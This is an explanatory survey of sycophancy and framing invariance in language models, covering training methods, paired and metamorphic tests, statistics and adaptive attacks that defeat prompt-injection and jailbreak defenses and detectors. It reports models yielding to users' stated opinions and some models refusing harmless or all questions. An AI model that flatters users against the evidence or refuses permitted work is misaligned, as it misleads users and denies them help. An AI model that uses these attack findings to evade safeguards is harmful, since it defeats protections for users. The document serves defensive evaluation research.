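In fact checking, training the model to resist pressure made it far worse at using evidence. A reference note is a relevant fact, not framing, so invariance to framing doesn't require ignoring it. On the second test, however, updating on evidence improved. Ma and colleagues also count small losses as trade-offs, including one of 1.2 points, so their tally overstates how consistent the problem is. Training on both goals helped, but it still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and test.

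They suggest that yielding and updating share mechanisms inside the model. Of the 50 neurons most involved in each behavior, 32 to 45 were the same on the test of misconceptions, and the two behaviors shifted the models' internal states in similar directions. Part of this overlap may arise because both measurements compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that doesn't, so they would also capture the model's response to any second message.

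The untrained models had a related weakness. They corrected their answers 7 to 15 points less often on average when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion ("I think ..."). More invariance would help here, since only the framing changed and the evidence stayed the same. Not every remedy for sycophancy makes a model ignore evidence, as Claude Sonnet's response to added arguments in the SWAY study indicates.

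### Training a model to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, proposed teaching both skills together. Their method, persuasion-balanced training, works as follows:

1. Two small models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the model writes several alternative replies under different instructions, for example to be stubborn or open to persuasion. This produces a tree of possible conversations.
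2. Each reply scores a point if its answer is correct, plus the points of all the replies that grow out of it.
3. The researchers pair replies to the same message that give different answers, and train a model to prefer the one with the higher score.
4. They balance the pairs, so that the model practices accepting good arguments as often as resisting bad ones.

They then tested conversations in which the other speaker was wrong half of the time and right the other half.

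| Llama 3.1 model and training | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 8B, resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| 8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
| 70B, none | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| 70B, resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| 70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training improved both skills on both models. The comparison with resist-only training is fairer for the smaller model, because some resist-only runs left the 70B model refusing to answer any questions. On a third model, Mistral 7B, balanced training lowered willingness to accept corrections by about six points but still raised the overall score.

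Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy when the trained 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it assigned to its current answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. This behavior resembles the 85% strategy above, in which the model switches when it is unsure. But it doesn't account for the user's reliability, so an expert with a correct but surprising answer would have trouble persuading such a model.

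Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, added that missing piece. If the model's confidence in its answer is p and the source is right with probability r, the odds in favor of the source's answer are (1 − p)r / (p(1 − r)). These odds exceed 1 exactly when r > p, so the model should switch only then. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.8, they are 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7, which corresponds to the 63% probability in the earlier example.

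Ordinary preference training can't teach this rule if its labels don't depend on the source's reliability. When Yang and Yeung gave more weight to accepting testimony, Qwen2.5-7B accepted more testimony from both reliable and worthless sources. At the lowest weight it never switched for a reliable source, and at the highest it never rejected a worthless one. They then stated each source's reliability in the prompt and trained the model to prefer the action that the rule prescribes. It made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training and 72% when the prompt explained what to do but the model wasn't trained. When fine-tuned to imitate the correct responses instead, it was right only 50% of the time.

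The trained model relied on whatever reliability the source claimed for itself. When an independent audit contradicted the claim, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, down from 46% before training. A manipulator would only have to claim a high reliability figure. Most users don't state a figure, and it is an open question whether the method works with the vaguer signs of reliability in ordinary conversation.

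Wang and colleagues instead made the cue uninformative during training. To two-option questions, they added a claim that most people chose a certain answer, and the claim was right half of the time. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers regardless of the claim. On questions from the subjects used in training, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B rose from 71.3% to 78.3% with a correct claim, but it rose more without any claim, from 66.2% to 80.8%. A correct claim had helped by five points before training and no longer helped afterwards. Ignoring the majority makes sense when it is right only half of the time, as in the training data, but it discards useful information when the majority is right more often.

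### Knowing which framing is irrelevant

Image researchers encountered the same conflict earlier. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a classifier can fail. It can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the picture's meaning hasn't changed, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the meaning has changed, for example when somebody turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels.

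Defenses that stop a model from reacting to irrelevant changes can also make it miss relevant ones. One classifier of handwritten digits came with a proof that it would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images, no matter how an attacker changed them within a set limit. Tramèr and colleagues drew 50 images by hand that stayed within the limit but looked like different digits to people. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 12% of them. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed the original label even when the changes had turned the image into a different digit.

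A simple measure of distance can't always separate changes that matter from changes that don't. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into another digit has size 5, while some harmless changes, such as shifting the whole digit sideways, have size 8. To reliably recognize the shifted 3, a classifier would have to ignore all changes up to size 8, but then it would also miss the change to another digit.

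A better distance measure would put every picture of a 3 closer to every other 3 than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as recognizing the digits. With the measure, you could keep one labeled example of each digit and correctly label any new picture by finding its nearest example. Conversely, you could build the measure from a perfect classifier by setting the distance to 0 between pictures that get the same label and 1 between all others.

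The same argument applies to text. A program that could determine whether any two yes-no questions have the same correct answer could also answer every yes-no question, including ones that nobody has solved. It would compare each question with "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" and answer yes if the two matched and no otherwise.

A rewriter can correct spelling, sort answer options or state both halves of a probability without knowing the answer, because these changes are safe whatever the answer is. Similarly, in the image experiments, training on changes that people agree are harmless, such as small rotations, reduced excessive invariance, though the defended models still did worse on the altered digits than an undefended one. Mentions of opinions, expertise, purpose or distress are harder to handle because their relevance varies between requests. To decide whether to remove "I'm a nurse", a rewriter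 has to work out whether a nurse should get a different answer, which requires starting to answer the question.

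## How invariance can be tested

A tester doesn't need a general rule for which framing matters, because people can check a few hundred chosen pairs of prompts by hand.

The method comes from metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique from 1998 that checks how a program's outputs relate to each other instead of comparing each one with a known answer. A program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea to language models in a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different place name in a review, and check that the answer stays the same. Its directional expectation tests make a change that should matter and check that the answer moves in the expected direction. A defense against framing needs both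 kinds, since a model that gave the same answer to every input would pass every invariance test.

### The paired test

A test of invariance to framing has six steps:

1. Write down which changes count as framing and what has to stay the same. "The user states a wrong opinion before the question" is specific enough to test, but "different wording" isn't.
2. Build matched pairs of prompts that differ only in one such change.
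3. Have people judge whether the two prompts in each pair should get the same answer, without showing them what the model answered. Discard the pairs that fail.
4. Run every prompt at least twice with the same settings.
5. Compute the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the answer changes with the framing.
6. Compute how often the answer changes when the same prompt runs again, and subtract this from the flip rate.

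Step 5 needs a rule for when two answers count as the same, which is easy to write for multiple-choice questions and harder for free text. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, so two runs agree if they book the same meeting, even if they took different actions.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) shows why step 6 matters. The study tested 25 language models that grade other models' work. In one task, the models rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5 under two wordings of the same instruction.

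| Model | Rating changed with the wording | Rating changed on a repeat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.2% | 0.0% | 33.2 points |
| Claude Haiku | 20.8% | 0.2% | 20.6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.0% | 9.8% | 6.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 38.4% | 33.0% | 5.4 points |

Without the repeats, DeepSeek would look like the most sensitive of the four models to wording, even though most of its changes also happen without rewording.

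Subtraction can also make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose a model says yes with probability p under one wording and q under the other. Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two rates from the third leaves (p − q)². A wording that moves the model from 50% yes to 70% yes therefore adds only 4 points to the flip rate. If the model is at 50% under one wording, the result can't exceed 25 points, because p and q can't be more than 0.5 apart.

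For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the model gives the same answer on fewer than 90% of repeats, which rules out DeepSeek's row in the table. They learned the need for this rule from a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect of wording.

When a framing points toward one answer, p − q is a better measure than the flip rate. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, use it to measure the effect of a user's objection to a model's answer. Their control is the same conversation, character for character, with only the objection deleted. The effect of the objection is the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

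The same comparison works for other kinds of output. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score progress on a task from images. Their scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the same instruction ran ten times and 0.52 across paraphrases. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between two lists of recommended products as the number of brands on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 when the same prompt ran twice, but 0.29 after a cosmetic change such as replacing "best" with "top". Jack and colleagues work for a company in this market. They also measured the repeats on a separate set of prompts, which makes the comparison less exact than a paired one, but the gap is probably too large for the difference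 in prompts to explain.

The repeat rate is itself an estimate. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) treats a lead of 5.78% of the test items as real because it exceeds the 5.37% of answers that changed between two runs, but acknowledges that two runs are weak evidence when the two figures are so close.

### Errors in the pairs

A changed answer is a failure only if the two prompts should have received the same answer. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 automated tests on three older models, and an average of 18% failed. They examined 967 failures by hand and found that only 62% were real. Most false alarms occurred because the program that altered the text changed it too much or too little. In one case it misspelled "capital" as "apitpul", which is hard for anyone to read. If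 62% of all the failures were real, the real failure rate was closer to 11%.

A second program can filter out bad pairs. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (Chen and Besenk, 2026) kept an altered text only if a language model classified it and the original as implying each other, and if it wasn't much less natural than the original. For a small classifier of film reviews, deleting an influential word changed the prediction in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% also passed the filter.

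The true rate is probably in between, because the filter for equivalent meaning discards many good pairs. When people checked a sample, 179 of the 189 texts that passed the filter kept their correct label (94.7%), but so did 66 of the 108 that failed. The filter can also let through obvious mistakes. In one of Chen and Besenk's examples, "a fresh perspective" became "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" and passed with an equivalence score of 0.65, against a threshold of 0.08. A classifier may well be right to change its label for that sentence.

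Checks on ordinary paraphrases find fewer errors. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five people judged 1,072 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of them. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a language model found that only five of 2,400 rewordings changed the meaning. Even a small error rate matters if the flip rate is also small. If 2% of pairs aren't equivalent and the model rightly answers them differently, a measured flip rate of 3% is mostly error in the test.

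Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their benchmark partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made a perfectly consistent model look inconsistent. The new version automatically checks that paired instructions allow the same answers and don't reverse their meaning. This check can't show that "factually correct" and "accurate" require the same judgment. People could check all 40 pairs of instructions, but Bellibatlu and colleagues didn't have this done for the release.

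### What one flip rate hides

Even with sound pairs, one number can combine largely unrelated behaviors. Huang and Zhang tested 11 current models on 240 short moral stories. After the model judged an action, the user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without giving an opinion. The table shows how much each kind of reply from the user increased the share of changed answers.

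| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

GPT-5 mini would rank worst of these four on a benchmark that used only opinions and third on one that used only disputes. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the two rankings had almost no correlation.

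The choice of questions matters as much. On ten stories where Sonnet 5 was close to undecided, the opposite opinion raised the share of changed answers by 91.7 percentage points. A tester could get a high or low flip rate from the same model by choosing harder or easier questions. Testers can avoid this by reporting results separately for questions on which the model is certain and those on which it is uncertain.

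When a question has a correct answer, the direction of each change also matters, because a count of flips includes both corrected mistakes and new ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* separately reports how often a paraphrase turns a right answer wrong and how often it turns a wrong answer right.

### Showing that an effect is small

Suppose a test on 100 pairs finds that a cue raises the error rate by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +8. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the cue could still be raising the error rate by 8 points. A small enough test will find no significant difference for almost any defense.

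An equivalence test requires positive evidence of invariance. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter in practice, say 2 points. The data must then rule out effects of +2 points or more and of −2 points or less. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard version, two one-sided tests (TOST). At the usual 5% level, a result passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval in the example runs from −1.2 to +7.2, so it fails. With 10,000 pairs and an estimated effect of 1 point, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4. That effect would be statistically significant but small enough to pass.

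*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models keep their safety scores when software has them work in steps or in groups, with a preregistered equivalence margin of 2 points. Two of these set-ups each lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin. In a smaller experiment, changing factual questions from multiple choice to free text lowered scores by 1.0 point. That drop was not significant, but there were too few data to show equivalence.

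The average change across models can also fall within the margin when the changes for individual models do not. In a third set-up, which splits each question into parts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a sycophancy test and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. Those two changes average +1.0, well within the margin.

The tester has to set the margin before seeing the data, since afterwards it is always possible to choose one wide enough for the result to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin that each result would have passed, but claims only to have excluded effects larger than that margin. One replication with 33 samples found a difference of 0.08 standard deviations but could exclude only differences of 0.43 or more, so the paper calls it inconclusive.

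### How many pairs are enough

Suppose 300 independent pairs produce no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the test rules out flip rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. For n pairs without a flip, the limit is about 3/n, which is high for small samples. Huang and Zhang point out that after 21 identical answers to a question, the model might still give the other answer up to 13% of the time.

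The pairs have to be independent. Thirty questions with ten rewordings each also make 300 pairs, but a model that is stable on one rewording of a question will often be stable on the other nine. In the worst case, the test has only 30 independent cases, and the limit is nearly 10%. Models may not be independent either. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that rewording changed verdicts on all four of their tasks, but once they treated models from the same company as related, only two of the effects clearly exceeded the study's 2-point threshold.

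A flip rate below 1% may be good enough for users who aren't trying to break anything, but an attacker can keep trying new framings. If 0.1% of framings succeed and an attacker tries 1,000 independent ones, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The test with 300 pairs would find no flips 74% of the time, so it would most likely miss this weakness.

About 3,000 pairs without a flip would bring the upper limit on the flip rate down to 0.1%, but that limit holds only for framings picked at random, and a real attacker learns from each failure. Tests of average behavior therefore can't settle whether a defense is secure. A proof could, but the certificates for smoothing cover only changes to a few tokens.

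### Tests with an adaptive attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

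Three of the 12 defenses work mainly by changing the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, and RPO adds an instruction found by automated search. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Adaptive jailbreaks succeeded against RPO 98% of the time.

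All three add something to the prompt and leave the attacker's text in place. None of the 12 defenses paraphrases its input or converts it to a canonical form, so the study provides little direct evidence about rewriting. Its results for detectors are more relevant, because a detector, like a rewriter, is a second model that processes the attack before the target model does. The attackers found texts that fooled both the detector and the target model, with success rates above 90% for three detectors and 71% for the fourth.

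The attackers had large computing budgets and, when attacking detectors, could see the score after each attempt. The figures therefore show that a determined attacker can break these defenses, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

There are few direct adaptive tests of rewriting. In one, revised attacks got past the tool-output firewall. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested a system that paraphrases the user's query before searching a collection of documents. Paraphrasing typically reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than 10%. An attacker who prepared for several paraphrases did as well as before or better, even when the system used different ones. But the defense rewrote only the query, not the malicious document, so the result doesn't show how well a document sanitizer would work.

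Test results depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive one for a range of defenses. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, a much smaller increase than Nasr and colleagues found.

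Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) varied the attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They had 16 AI agents share notes while searching for injections in 100 scenarios, and they switched off the separate defenses that normally surround Google's models to test only the models themselves. With up to 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attack in all 100 scenarios when any of three weaker Gemini models ran the agents, but in 87 when Argon itself ran them. When Argon's agents had up to 320 attempts, it resisted in only 66.

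The first result limits the success rate only for the attacker tested. By the 3/n rule, 100 scenarios without a success put that rate below about 3%, which alone would have looked like strong evidence of security. A better attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios with the same number of attempts.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense. *RAISED* tested its own method and others against an automated attacker, but in most cases the attacker never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness.

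Some defenses do better against persistent attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model's prompt. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. A fixed program can recognize a known secret more easily than a sycophantic answer or a disguised request.

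### What a test should report

A low flip rate or attack success rate can have several explanations, some of them bad for users. The table lists what else a reader needs to know.

| What to report | What could otherwise go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Effects of correct cues as well as wrong ones | The model ignores everything users tell it |
| Cues in new wordings and positions | The protection works only for cues like those in training |
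| Answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | The model refuses anything that looks suspicious |
| Quality of ordinary answers, with and without the defense | The rewriter drops details that users need |
| The attacker's model, knowledge of the defense and number of attempts | The attacker was weak |
| Results for each model and type of framing | Opposite effects cancel out in the average |
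| Separate tests of the rewriter | The rewriter obeys the text it should be cleaning |

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring how often an agent system asks the user for approval. A defense that asks about every action may stop most attacks, but users will soon approve requests without reading them.

When testing a trained defense, the attacker should be trained against the defended model. An attacker trained only against the original model might fail simply because it had not adapted to the defended one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for the original model and for each version with consistency training.

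A tester can examine a rewriter without running the target model. Each of the three conditions on a canonicalizer has a corresponding measurement: the share of equivalent input pairs that the rewriter turns into identical text, the share of rewrites that people judge to have kept the meaning, and the share of rewrites that a second pass leaves unchanged.

The first figure also limits the share of pairs that framing can affect. If 80% of pairs come out identical, the target model gets the same input for both prompts in those pairs, so any difference in its answers is noise and framing can affect at most the remaining 20%. This holds only for the prompts in the test, so the rewriter should also face an adaptive attacker that tries to make it follow an injected instruction, pass on a manipulative framing, or leave out a fact that changes the answer. Paraphrasers do sometimes carry out injected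 instructions.

### What internal measurements add

Measurements inside a model can help testers find the prompts most likely to cause a flip. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. In a model that answers questions about medical images, entropy from a single run predicted which answers would flip under a paraphrase. An answer that flipped had higher entropy than one that didn't about 82% of the time. When the model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%.

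Chen and Besenk used a model's probabilities to choose which word to change. They hid each word in turn, found the one that affected the prediction most, and had a language model remove or weaken it. After filtering, this produced failures in 4.63% of attempts, a modest gain over the 3.91% for words chosen at random.

Internal measurements can also show whether a defense has removed a cue's influence or only reduced it in the cases tested. After consistency training, some attention heads can still carry a cue even when a test finds no flips, and a cue in a new position could affect the answer through them.

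Similar internal states don't guarantee the same answer, because a small difference can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. An attacker who knows which measurement a defense relies on can also search for prompts that look normal by that measure. Internal measurements are therefore most useful for choosing which prompts to test, and testing for invariance still requires comparing the model's answers to those prompts.
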